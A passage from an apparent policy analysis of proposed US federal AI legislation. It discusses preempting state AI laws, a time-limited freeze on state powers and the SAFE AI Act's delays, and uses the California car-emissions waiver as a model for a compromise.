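The expiry date makes the freeze less harmful than a permanent one, since states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. A better draft would also have started the freeze only once the federal duties applied. If most of those duties were delayed for 18 months, as most measures are in the SAFE AI Act, preemption from the first day would leave developers with weaker rules than they have now for half of the three years.

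By December the politics had changed. None of the three current bills would displace stronger state laws, and Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling". But preemption could easily return, because it is the main thing supporters of strong federal rules can offer the industry and many Republicans in exchange for votes.

Federal law on car emissions offers a possible compromise. Since 1967 it has generally barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, but it lets California apply for a waiver, and since 1977 it has let other states copy California's rules. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, and one state can still try something stricter. A federal AI law could make the same exception for California or Illinois, but the federal government could later withdraw it. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's car waivers, and the state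 sued.
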